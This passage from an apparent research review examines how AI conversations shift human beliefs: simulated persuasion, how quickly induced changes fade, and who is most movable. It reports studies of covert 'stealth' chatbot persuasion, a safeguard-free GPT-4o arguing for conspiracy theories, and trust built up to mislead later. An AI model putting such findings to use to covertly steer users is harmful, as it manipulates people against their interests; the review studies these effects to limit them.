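Only Llama's average difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing six models. The lack of significant bias in the other five is weaker evidence for the simulations than it sounds, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. GPT-5-Mini's errors were the second-largest, but they mostly cancelled, which gave it the smallest average difference. Some errors also cancelled between topics, so a model could be biased one way on basic income and the other way on football.

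Each simulation started from the person's real stance, so an error in the final stance is an equal error in the estimated change. The last column therefore also shows the models' error in predicting individual changes, which ranged from 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. By comparison, the comments on basic income lowered people's support by about 0.4 points on average. The comparison of the six models lacks a useful baseline, a simulator that predicts no change for anyone. Its average error would equal the average size of people's real changes.

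People often kept their stance after reading the comments, but those who changed it tended to move further than the models predicted. The models predicted small changes more often, and mostly put too many people at neutral and too few at the extremes. A penalty on squared shifts, if calculated from these predictions, would be too low for the few people who change a lot.

The models also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. Participants ranked the three comments they had read, and the average correlation between a person's ranking and the simulated ranking was between −0.04 and 0.02, depending on the model. The models tended to rank the same comments highly whichever person they were simulating, while people disagreed with one another.

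Pohl and colleagues found that removing the persona's demographics, personality scores or both from three models' prompts made the simulations neither reliably better nor reliably worse. This is probably because these traits predicted little about how the real participants changed. Some models responded to them anyway. GPT-5.2's simulated changes, for example, varied with ethnicity and education, so a penalty based on its simulations could differ between ethnic groups for no reason found in people's behaviour.

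The wording of the question affected some models' simulated answers more than it affected people's answers. Half the participants saw each statement in a negated form. Among people, support for basic income fell by 0.43 points with one wording and 0.36 with the other. In the simulations by Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model overall, the corresponding drops were 0.54 and 0.05.

All six models failed when they had to predict a person's starting stance from the rest of the profile. They predicted too few strong opinions, and their final stances then differed systematically from people's. A designer using such a simulator would therefore have to ask users what they think before the system influences them.

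### Drift over repeated rounds

A correct starting stance helps only in the first round, because each later prediction starts from the stance the model itself produced in the round before. Pohl and colleagues expect errors to build up as a result, and call this build-up "simulation drift". They tested only single updates, so they inferred drift from their results and did not measure it.

Suppose someone strongly agrees with a claim and will go on doing so, but a simulator moves their simulated stance a fifth of the way to neutral in every round. On a scale where 2 is strong agreement and 0 is neutral, the simulated stance falls from 2 to 1.6 after one round and to 0.66 after five. Subtracting a simulated baseline does not solve this. If a chatbot permanently moved a person from 1 to 2, the simulated copies with and without the chatbot would start 1 point apart but be only 0.33 apart after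 five rounds, so the penalty would be calculated as if the permanent shift had mostly faded.

Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested simulations over several rounds in *DEBATE*. They put 2,788 people in the United States into groups of four, and each person discussed a topic with each of the other three in turn. Participants privately rated their agreement on a six-point scale before and after. Language models then simulated the participants under two conditions. In the first, the model was given what people had really written up to that point. In the second, it continued from its own earlier messages, as any forecast of an untried policy would have to. Errors were consistently larger in the second condition, as expected if simulations drift.

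Simulated groups also moved closer to agreement than real groups did. Over the discussion, the standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 among people and by 0.34 among participants simulated with an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one conversation, a participant distrusted mainstream news throughout, while the simulated version of that participant said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

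This study also has some of the most encouraging results for simulation. After Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on other groups' discussions, the spread fell by only 0.06, much closer to the human figure. Fine-tuning also improved predictions of individual changes, for three models and on topics left out of training, though gaps remained.

Simulated people may also change their minds without being influenced. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports that simulated participants in a discussion changed position about as much when they could not see one another's contributions as when they could. They changed much less when reminded of their starting positions. A simulated baseline would reveal such changes, as long as the copy without the chatbot answers the same questions the same number of times.

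Such reminders may partly explain why studies disagree about how much simulations exaggerate opinion change. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared 526 simulated people with the participants in America in One Room, a deliberative poll that surveyed people before and after they received balanced information. Gemini, Claude and Llama models changed their answers by five to seven times as much as people did. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) also found too much change. It used 12 open models to simulate 341 people who had rated political statements, seen others' ratings and then had a chance to revise their own. Eleven of the 12 models followed the others' ratings more closely than people did, and the simulated changes correlated only weakly with those of the people being simulated. The models had to generate their own starting ratings, which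 Pohl and colleagues found to be a cause of failure.

### Which arguments persuade

ChangeMyView also allows a test on opinions that people hold outside an experiment. Posters there award a "delta" to replies that change their view. For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately, given no information about the poster beyond the post.

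The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and p_e is the share expected if their judgements were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Since half of these replies had earned a delta, p_e is 0.5 however often a model's answer is yes. GPT-5.5 had the highest kappa, 0.178, which means that its answers matched the posters' on 59% of replies. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, 0.079, or 54% agreement.

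The models agreed with one another more than with the posters, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548. This alone doesn't show that they share a mistaken idea of persuasion. Whether someone changes their mind depends on much that isn't in the post, so even two perfect forecasters could agree with each other far more than with the posters. The study didn't include human forecasters, so we can't tell how much agreement with the posters is achievable.

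The features associated with successful persuasion give better evidence of a systematic difference. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means that persuasion was more likely when the feature was present, and one below 1 means that it was less likely. Figures marked with an asterisk are not statistically significant.

| Feature | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reply | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Reply contains links | 1.16 | 1.11 |
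| Reply uses words that the post does not | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Reply uses definite words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01* |
| Reply uses "we" and "our" | 1.03* | 0.90 |
| Post uses "I" and "my" | 0.99* | 1.16 |

Replies that brought in new material tended to persuade people but not models, which were more likely to accept replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave too little weight to emotion. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals persuaded 42% of posters, but the models accepted only 24% of them on average. There were only about 60 such replies, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Replies that combined an appeal to the writer's experience or authority with other kinds of appeal persuaded models more often than people. A penalty based on the models' judgements would therefore tend to be too low for a chatbot that plays on emotions and too high for one that cites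 its credentials.

The models made similar numbers of errors but of different kinds. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%, when the true share was 50%. MiniMax-M2.5 accepted almost exactly 50%, but it misjudged about 43.5% of the replies, wrongly accepting about as many as it wrongly rejected.

The prompt could matter as much as the choice of model. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to convince. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to 20%. Models may be more likely to give in to whoever is addressing them when they play the poster. A designer without human data could get a penalty four times as large from one prompt as from the other.

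A penalty also requires an estimate of how likely each change is, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't provide. *Change My View?* (2026) uses the same forum but asks models to rate a poster's chance of changing their mind from 1 to 10, converts the rating into a probability, and compares the forecasts with a baseline that always predicts the average rate. Deltas are a crude measure because they don't distinguish a small concession from a complete reversal, and a reply that didn't receive one may still have moved the poster a little or persuaded them later in the discussion.

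### Beliefs traced message by message

Most persuasion studies measure beliefs only at the start and end of a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) introduced PersuasionTrace, a system that also asks people how much they agree with a claim after every message they receive. In the main experiments, GPT-5 argued for the side the participant did not favour, usually over four turns and for at most ten minutes.

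In 84 conversations about whether social media is making people stupid, the researchers grouped participants by how their beliefs changed over time. One group of 44 people ended only about 4 points out of 100 closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted partway back and settled about 44 points closer. The overall average of 23 points describes neither group well.

The researchers set the clustering algorithm to find two groups, and they acknowledge that it separated people largely by how far they moved, so the groups may not be two kinds of people. Each person also had only one conversation, so the study didn't test whether someone whose view of social media moved 44 points would move at all on another topic.

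The researchers then built a simulated person whose beliefs sit outside the language model, in a Bayesian network. This is a set of claims with a probability for every combination of true and false, so that a change in one belief affects the others. For the claim about social media, one of the related beliefs is that feeds of short posts reduce attention spans. After each message from the persuader, the simulator goes through three steps:

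1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. For each one, it estimates which beliefs the argument concerns, how relevant it is to them, which way it points, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
2. The program updates the network. It turns each argument into a likelihood ratio, which multiplies the odds of the belief as in Bayes' rule.
3. A language model writes the simulated person's reply, based on the updated beliefs and the conversation so far.

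For an argument in favour of a belief, the likelihood ratio is

LR = 1 + f · 2(p − 0.5)

where p is how strongly the argument supports the persuader's side, from 0 to 1, and f combines its relevance with the simulated person's susceptibility to that kind of rhetoric. Suppose f = 0.5 and p = 0.9, which gives a ratio of 1.4. If the person was 50% sure that short posts reduce attention spans, they are now 58% sure. If they think social media make people stupid with a probability of 80% when that belief is true and 30% when it is false, their agreement with the main claim rises from 55% to 59%.

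Moore and colleagues compared this simulator with two prompted language models. One played the person, and the other also had a description of the network in its prompt but did not carry out the updates.

| | Bayesian network | Prompted model | Prompted model with network description | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score (0–100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Replay error | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |
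| Gap between persuading for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
| Rank of a persuader that only repeats its claim | 6th of 6 | 2nd of 6 | 1st of 6 | – |

The high human-likeness scores came from a language model, GPT-5.4, which read 50 conversations of each kind along with the beliefs reported after each message. A smaller model from the same family ran the network's first and third steps. GPT-5.4 also rated the network slightly above real people, although the difference was not significant. At most, the scores show that the simulated person's behaviour looks plausible to a language model, which does not establish that it matches what any particular person would do.

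Replay error is closer to what a penalty needs. To measure it, Moore and colleagues started each simulator from a real participant's beliefs, then compared its final beliefs and the changes in its related beliefs with those of people who had started from similar beliefs. The three simulators' replay errors differed by only 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The test covered a single claim, and they call it a pilot signal.

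All three simulators also had smaller errors than the human reference, which used one real person's outcome to predict another's. But a simulator that gave everyone the median outcome would do at least as well as that reference on average, because it would avoid the large errors that come from matching someone who changed a lot with someone who didn't. A simulator can therefore have a low replay error even if its simulated people never change their minds as real people do.

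The simulators differ more clearly on the other two tests. In one pair of conversations, the model with the network description went from 1% to 93% agreement that felons should regain the vote when GPT-5 argued for it, but stayed at 99% when GPT-5 argued against it. The prompted models also responded strongly to a persuader that only declared the claim true or false in every message. On internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments moved the prompted model by less than one percentage point, while repetition moved it from 3% to 92%. Of the six persuaders, repetition ranked first or second against the prompted models, ahead of several leading language models, but last against the network.

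No human participants faced the persuader that only repeated its claim, so the experiment doesn't show where people would have ranked it, though they seem unlikely to have put it first. The network's resistance is also partly built in, because the network responds to arguments and a bare assertion contains almost none. One language model proposed the related beliefs and the links between them, and another supplied the probabilities, so the network reflects how language models expect beliefs to fit together.

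### From average effects to one person's shift

Errors about individuals would matter less if simulations got average effects right, but a simulation can give realistic answers and still get these effects wrong. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three small language models simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The models' errors in predicting individual answers were only 7% larger than those of simple regressions, but their errors in estimating the messages' average effects were about twice as large as the regressions'.

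Choosing the most realistic simulation could make estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts by how well the simulated answers matched those of people who had seen no message, as a designer might before launching a new system. The best-matching prompt increased the error in estimated effects in eight of nine cases. The models were old and small, so the size of the errors may be different with newer ones.

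Even a perfectly accurate average would be enough for only some penalties. If a system treats everyone alike and the penalty adds up their shifts, the total depends only on the average. A penalty on squared shifts also depends on how the shifts are distributed. In the 84 conversations about social media, this penalty would be 522 per person if everyone had moved by the average of 23 points, but at least 917 given the two groups' actual averages. A chatbot that adapts to each user also can't use an average to determine which users it should avoid influencing.

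Larger models may simulate individuals more accurately. In two model families that Pohl and colleagues tested, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, the largest standard model had the smallest error. The better of these two models was still off by 0.69 points, no better than Gemini 3 Flash. Giving models a person's starting stance helped far more than describing their personality, so measuring users better may improve simulations more than adding detail to personas.

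Researchers also can't directly observe how much a message changes one person's mind, because the same person can't both read it and not read it. Pohl and colleagues and Chuang and colleagues both measured change from before to after, with no comparison group that read nothing. Moore and colleagues had a control group discuss an unrelated topic, but it had only nine people. Researchers could test whether the people a simulator predicts will move most do move further than similar people in a control group, but none of these studies did.

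These studies also measured change over very short periods. Pohl and colleagues asked for the final stance immediately after the comments, the group discussions took less than half an hour, and the conversations with GPT-5 had a ten-minute limit. In the conversations with GPT-5, the people whose views moved furthest had begun to move back within the ten minutes.

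## How long belief changes from AI conversations last

If people can start to move back toward their earlier beliefs within ten minutes, the size of a penalty depends on when the designer measures the shift. A dynamics model therefore needs a decay rate for how quickly a shift fades after the conversation ends. Suppose a chatbot moves a user 10 points on a 100-point scale, and half of the remaining shift fades every three and a half months. The shift is 9.9 points after a day but 0.9 points after a year, so a penalty on the shift after a year is less than a tenth as large as one on the shift after a day. If the penalty adds up the shift over every day, it would be about a fifth as large if half of the remaining shift faded every three weeks instead.

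### Follow-ups from ten days to ten months

The best-known follow-up, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found almost no decay. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory for three rounds, while a control group talked to it about a neutral topic. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21%, or 16.8 points more than in the control group on a 100-point scale. Two months later, belief had risen by an estimated 0.03 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.2 to 2.3. About 14% of participants missed the follow-up, but the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original belief. If the control group's belief stayed constant, even a rise of 2.3 points, the upper end of that interval, would imply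 a half-life of more than nine months for the effect.

Political attitudes seem to fade much faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement before and after talking to an AI that tried to persuade them. The control group had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% of GPT-4o's effect remained for a set of ten issues, and 42% for a much wider set. These figures come only from people who answered the follow-up survey, so they could be wrong for those who didn't.

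The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, argued for positions on British policy in text conversations. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In September 2026, 2,782 of about 4,000 participants rated their attitudes again, five to ten months after their conversations (median ten).

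The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (about 14% retained), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4 (about 5% retained). But the confidence interval for the human effect extends to 1.9 points, or 26% of the original, so both effects may have faded at the same rate. The Elaboration Likelihood Model might have predicted faster fading for the AI, because its long, rapid messages left less time for careful thought. People who had talked to an AI returned for the follow-up at a similar rate to those who had talked to a human, and the AI's remaining lead persisted after the researchers adjusted for dropout. They had not preregistered the follow-up.

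An effect on behaviour also disappeared. In a separate experiment, people who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than those who talked to canvassers. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and detected no effect of either kind of conversation on donations.

### Why one half-life does not fit

Under simple exponential decay, retention after time t is

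R(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life. Retention of 39% after one month, the midpoint of the two 2025 figures, gives a half-life of about three weeks. Retention of 14% after ten months gives about three and a half months, though the confidence interval for the remaining 1.9 points allows anything from about two to five months.

Neither half-life fits both results. With a half-life of three weeks, the 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point after ten months. With three and a half months, 82% of the effect would remain after one month, about twice what the 2025 study found. The two studies used different models and issues, and the 2025 study tried eight persuasion strategies while the 2026 study used only the one that had worked best. Part of the mismatch may therefore come from comparing different conversations. But it could also mean that one part of the effect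 fades quickly and another lasts:

R(t) = L + (1 − L) · 2^(−t/h)

Here L is the share of the effect that is permanent. If L is 0.14, the rest must fade with a half-life of 17 days for 39% of the total effect to remain after a month. In a dynamics model, each conversation would add 14% of its effect to a permanent component and 86% to one that fades.

The lasting part may also fade, only more slowly. The last two rows of this table fit both results equally well.

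| Decay model | 1 day | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of about three weeks | 97% | 39% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Half-life of three and a half months | 99% | 82% | 55% | 14% | 1% |
| 14% permanent, the rest with a half-life of 17 days | 97% | 39% | 16% | 14% | 14% |
| 25% with a half-life of a year, the rest with one of 13 days | 96% | 39% | 22% | 14% | 6% |

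A penalty on beliefs two years later would be more than twice as large under the permanent model as under the slow one. A follow-up at three months could in principle distinguish the two models, but their predictions for a 12.9-point effect differ by only 0.7 points then, and the ten-month estimate had a margin of error of about 1.5 points. These averages also don't distinguish between everyone keeping a seventh of their shift and one person in seven keeping all of it.

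A designer also can't assume that one curve applies to every belief. The permanent model predicts that about a fifth of an effect remains after two months, but Costello and colleagues found that nearly all of the effect on conspiracy beliefs remained. This may be because people keep hearing both sides of a policy debate but rarely hear a new case for a conspiracy theory they have come to doubt.

### Two weeks without detectable decay

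Some studies report no decay after two weeks, though this is limited evidence that the changes are permanent. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026), 200 Americans had a structured conversation with GPT-4.1 about the limits of their own knowledge. Another 200 spent the same time on unrelated topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs. The conversation raised intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong, by 0.187 points on a 7-point scale relative to the control group, and the effect was the same size 14 days later. The study had complete data for 346 of the 400 participants, with similar dropout in both groups.

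However, the confidence interval for the change in the effect ran from a loss of 0.09 points to a gain of 0.09, or about half the effect in size. With a half-life of three weeks, the effect would have shrunk by about 0.07 points by then. The result is therefore compatible with both no decay and the rapid early decay found for political attitudes.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that grew over two weeks. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their judgement and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

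Among the 47 people who returned after about two weeks, ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had urged leniency fell from 7.48 to 6.98 during the session and to 6.81 by the follow-up. But ratings of the control acts also fell by 0.17 points between the session and the follow-up, so the effect relative to the control acts stayed at 0.47 points. Ratings of the acts for which the chatbot had urged strictness rose by a further 0.23 points after the session, but this rise was not significant and was based on only 26 people. Extreme first ratings also tend to be followed by more moderate ones, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out as an explanation.

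Other effects faded within a week. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with either a bot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy or one that discussed cats and dogs. When 924 of them returned a week later, very little of the policy bot's effect on warmth towards Republicans remained. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) tested a fact-checking chatbot in three countries and found no significant benefit a week later.

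### When the comparison group moves

Retention depends on the difference between two groups, so it can fall even if nobody in the treated group changes back. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter by reanalysing an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people with strong misconceptions about psychology. One group talked to an AI that argued against their misconception, another read a textbook passage that corrected it indirectly, and a third had a neutral conversation with an AI.

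Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower in the first group than in the neutral group. Two months later the gap was 20.8 points, 57% of its initial size. The first group's belief had risen by only 6.0 points. The other 9.8 points of the narrowing, or 62%, came from the neutral group, whose belief fell even though nobody had corrected the misconception.

Part of that fall may again come from extreme ratings becoming more moderate, because the experiment targeted each person's most strongly held misconception. Dropout also matters, because 80% of the neutral group returned after two months, compared with 88% of the group that talked to the corrective AI. If the people missing from the neutral group believed their misconceptions much more strongly than the analysis assumed, the neutral group's share of the change could be as low as 39%.

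The conclusion about persistence also depends on the comparison. The AI's advantage over the textbook passage did not change detectably (9.8 points, then 8.2), because belief rose by similar amounts in both groups.

Fitting one decay rate to the gap between the treated and neutral groups gives a half-life of about two and a half months, while the treated group's own rise in belief implies nearly eight months. The shorter figure suits a penalty whose baseline is a neutral conversation, because people in the baseline would have partly abandoned the misconception anyway. But using it to predict users' beliefs would overestimate how quickly their misconceptions return. Modelling each group's beliefs over time separately, then subtracting one from the other, avoids this mistake.

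An effect can also last because of what people do after the conversation. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial in which some patients could use a healthcare chatbot until the end of their medical visit. Three to six months later, that access still affected which diagnostic tests they had. The paper suggests that patients may have continued to consult other AI tools, or that one exposure may have durably changed what they ask doctors for. A dynamics model would represent the first explanation as continued exposure and the second as slow decay. The two explanations predict different results if patients lose access to all such tools.

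### Whether repeated conversations add up

The shape of the decay curve matters most for people who use a chatbot regularly. Suppose each weekly conversation moves a user's belief by 1 point. If each shift decays entirely, with a half-life of three weeks, the total levels off at about 5 points. If 14% of each shift is permanent and the rest has a half-life of 17 days, the total reaches about 11 points after a year and keeps growing. Both calculations assume that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, which only a study of repeated exposure can test.

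*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing this in ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an unmodified version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. About 81% of each group completed the final survey.

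Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one openly persuasive conversation. The covert effect showed no clear growth across weekly surveys. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, but the effect on them was no larger.

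This is evidence that the effects of brief mentions don't add up over time, but it doesn't show what repeated full conversations would do. Four in ten participants assigned to the covert chatbot never saw it mention basic income. When it did, the sentences that named the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

The effect may also have stayed small because it faded between messages. The estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for such a message within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these estimates as causal, because the groups depend on what people chose to discuss. Their earlier test, which paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, gives better evidence of fading. A version that presented social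 media favourably moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations relative to a balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101, or 60% of the original, which is reasonably close to the 51% that the model with a permanent part predicts. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the main experiment but cancelled it because the effect was so small.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italians who discussed climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion. These ratings can't be added up to get the total change, because a person might report the same change twice or change back between sessions. The study also had no comparison group without conversations, and the dataset includes only people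 who completed all four sessions, out of 2,644 who registered.

There is more evidence of lasting change in how people feel about AI itself. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) had participants talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and reports that AI emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 Americans to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks and were asked weekly how much they preferred AI to humans for personal advice. The group without AI answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly results can show how the three versions diverge but not how fast any of them changes people's preferences compared with having no AI.

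To tell whether effects build up over repeated conversations or persist from earlier ones, researchers also need to measure the effect of a single conversation after the same amount of time. Kirk and colleagues made this comparison in their research on warm and cold chatbots. One group talked to a chatbot for four weeks. Another had a single session and completed the same measures of anxiety, loneliness and wellbeing a month later, after no further contact with the AI.

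## How much change differs between people and between outcomes

The decay rates in the last section describe averages, and very different individual changes can produce the same average. Suppose a chatbot shifts its users' beliefs by 5 points on average. A penalty on the squared shift averages 25 if everyone moved 5 points, but 250 if one person in ten moved 50 and the rest stayed where they were, because

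average squared shift = (average shift)² + variance of the shifts

and the variance is 0 when everyone moves equally but 225 when one person in ten does all the moving. A handful of people can account for nearly all of a squared penalty. If 1% of users move 50 points and everyone else moves 1, the average shift is only about 1.5 points, but that 1% contributes 96% of the average squared shift.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards then argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the two amounts did not differ significantly. But 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against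 the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues on factual claims and contested opinions, beliefs did not change at all in 22.1% of cases.

### Estimating one person's shift

Nobody can observe the same person both with and without a conversation, so researchers have to estimate each person's shift. A randomised trial shows how beliefs are distributed in each group, which is enough to estimate the average shift but not how much shifts vary. Suppose final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points in both groups. Those ratings could arise if everyone moved by the same amount. They could equally arise if the conversation reversed people's order, so that those who would have believed the claim most now believe it least, in which case the shifts would have a standard deviation of 40 points.

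Asking people for their opinions beforehand rules out most of this range, because opinions are stable over a short session. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with AI, the control group's opinions before and after correlated at 0.94. At that correlation, if opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, someone's first rating predicts their later one with a typical error of about 7 points. A 50-point rise in one person is almost certainly real, while a 5-point rise could easily be noise. Over a month, opinions drift for other reasons, so the first rating becomes a worse guide to the baseline.

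To separate noise from lasting differences between people, researchers need to put the same person through several conversations, ideally some persuasive and some neutral. A hierarchical model treats each person's typical shift as a draw from a population and pulls individual estimates towards the population average:

estimated shift = m + w(y − m), with w = V/(V + N/n)

Here m is the average shift in the population, y is the person's average measured shift over n conversations, V is the variance of true shifts between people, and N is the variance of the noise in one measurement. Suppose m is 5 and V and N are both 100. The estimate is 15 for someone who moves 25 points in a single conversation and 21 for someone who averages 25 points over four. The formula assumes that true shifts follow a bell curve. If a few people are far more movable than everyone else, the formula pulls their estimates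 too far towards the average, which makes the penalty too low for the people for whom it matters most.

Talk2AI, the Italian dataset described in the last section, has repeated conversations but no neutral ones. Carrillo and colleagues designed the sessions as ten-turn debates. The model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in participants' arguments, and the interface suggested ways for participants to challenge its replies.

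Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, fitted a hierarchical model to participants' weekly ratings of how much the conversations had changed their opinion. Everything they measured about the people and the conversations explained 17% of the variation in these ratings. Giving each person their own average in the model raised this to 55%. So stable differences between people that none of the measures captured accounted for more of the variation than all the measures together.

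Some people may be much easier to persuade than others, but differences in their average ratings could also come from how they used the scale. Ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, and someone who answers 50 every week gets a high average whatever the conversation did. Participants also weren't asked which way their opinion had moved. Most stayed about as convinced of their initial arguments as before, and Carrillo and colleagues interpret the ratings more as a sense of having been influenced than as lasting change. People may not be good judges of how much their opinions move. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants noticed a chatbot's opinions and their own moving closer together, but they perceived much less movement than the researchers measured.

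Another problem is that fewer than a third of the people who registered finished all four sessions. If people who distrust AI were more likely to drop out, the study would have underestimated how much people differ. The study also had no control group, so the claim in the title that only susceptible people can be persuaded goes well beyond the evidence.

### Who moves further

How much people change depends most clearly on their initial attitudes. In the 2025 trials of political persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues, which had 76,977 British participants, conversations with AI moved attitudes by 9.4 percentage points on average and by 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. For an AI that combined the most persuasive model, prompt and training, the estimates were 15.9 points on average and 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. The averaging models predict roughly this pattern, because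 people who disagree start further from the position being argued.

People's confidence in their position affects how easily they are persuaded, separately from which position they hold. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with an advisor who argued for an assigned answer. In the last experiment, each extra 10 points of initial confidence lowered the odds of persuasion by about a fifth. A user model that records only which side someone is on would leave out this effect.

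The evidence on trust in AI is less consistent. Costello and colleagues pooled four studies with 3,996 participants and used a causal forest, an algorithm that looks for characteristics predicting a larger or smaller effect. They measured the "swing", the difference in belief change between people whose chatbot argued for a theory and those whose chatbot argued against it. The estimated swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable quarter. It was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI and 4.2 points smaller for each standard deviation increase in AI use. It was also slightly smaller among more educated people. Age, race, religiosity and political views made no reliable difference.

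Only part of the gap between the quarters comes from differences between people, because the algorithm also took into account which theory they discussed and with which chatbot. Across theories, the swing ranged from 18.3 points for a cover-up at Area 51 to 38.7 for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, nearly the same range as between the quarters. A designer who attributed the whole gap to personal susceptibility would overestimate how much a person's susceptibility on one topic carries over to others.

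*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that persuasion did not differ significantly with trust in language models, familiarity with them, perceived neutrality, political interest or breadth of news consumption. Researchers can easily miss such differences, because when they split a sample in half and compare the effects in the two halves, the difference has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Studies may also measure different kinds of trust. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), emotional trust in a chatbot and trust in its competence predicted shifts in confidence in opposite directions.

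Trust also depends on what the AI has done before. In an experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 argued for the right answer on all four questions with some participants and on two of the four with others. Participants learned the right answer after each question. On a fifth question, GPT-5 always disagreed with the participant, and it persuaded 90% of the first group and 55% of the second. On comparable first questions, it persuaded 74%. A dynamics model should include trust in the internal state it updates, because a chatbot that gives good advice for a month may be making its user easier to mislead later.

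Personality has not predicted change reliably so far. Carrillo and colleagues found that agreeable and extraverted people reported more opinion change, but in *Personalized to Persuade* none of the five main personality traits predicted the shift in confidence. Results for need for cognition also conflict. People who enjoy thinking reported more change in Talk2AI but were the best at resisting persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. This may be because Jones and colleagues recorded whether people gave up their answer, often in response to a false argument, while Talk2AI recorded how influenced people felt. The Elaboration Likelihood Model is compatible with both results, since careful thought should make good arguments more persuasive and bad ones less so. Knowledge may have a similar effect. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments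 varied with how much people knew about the topic and how involved they were in it.

### Personalised messages and vulnerable users

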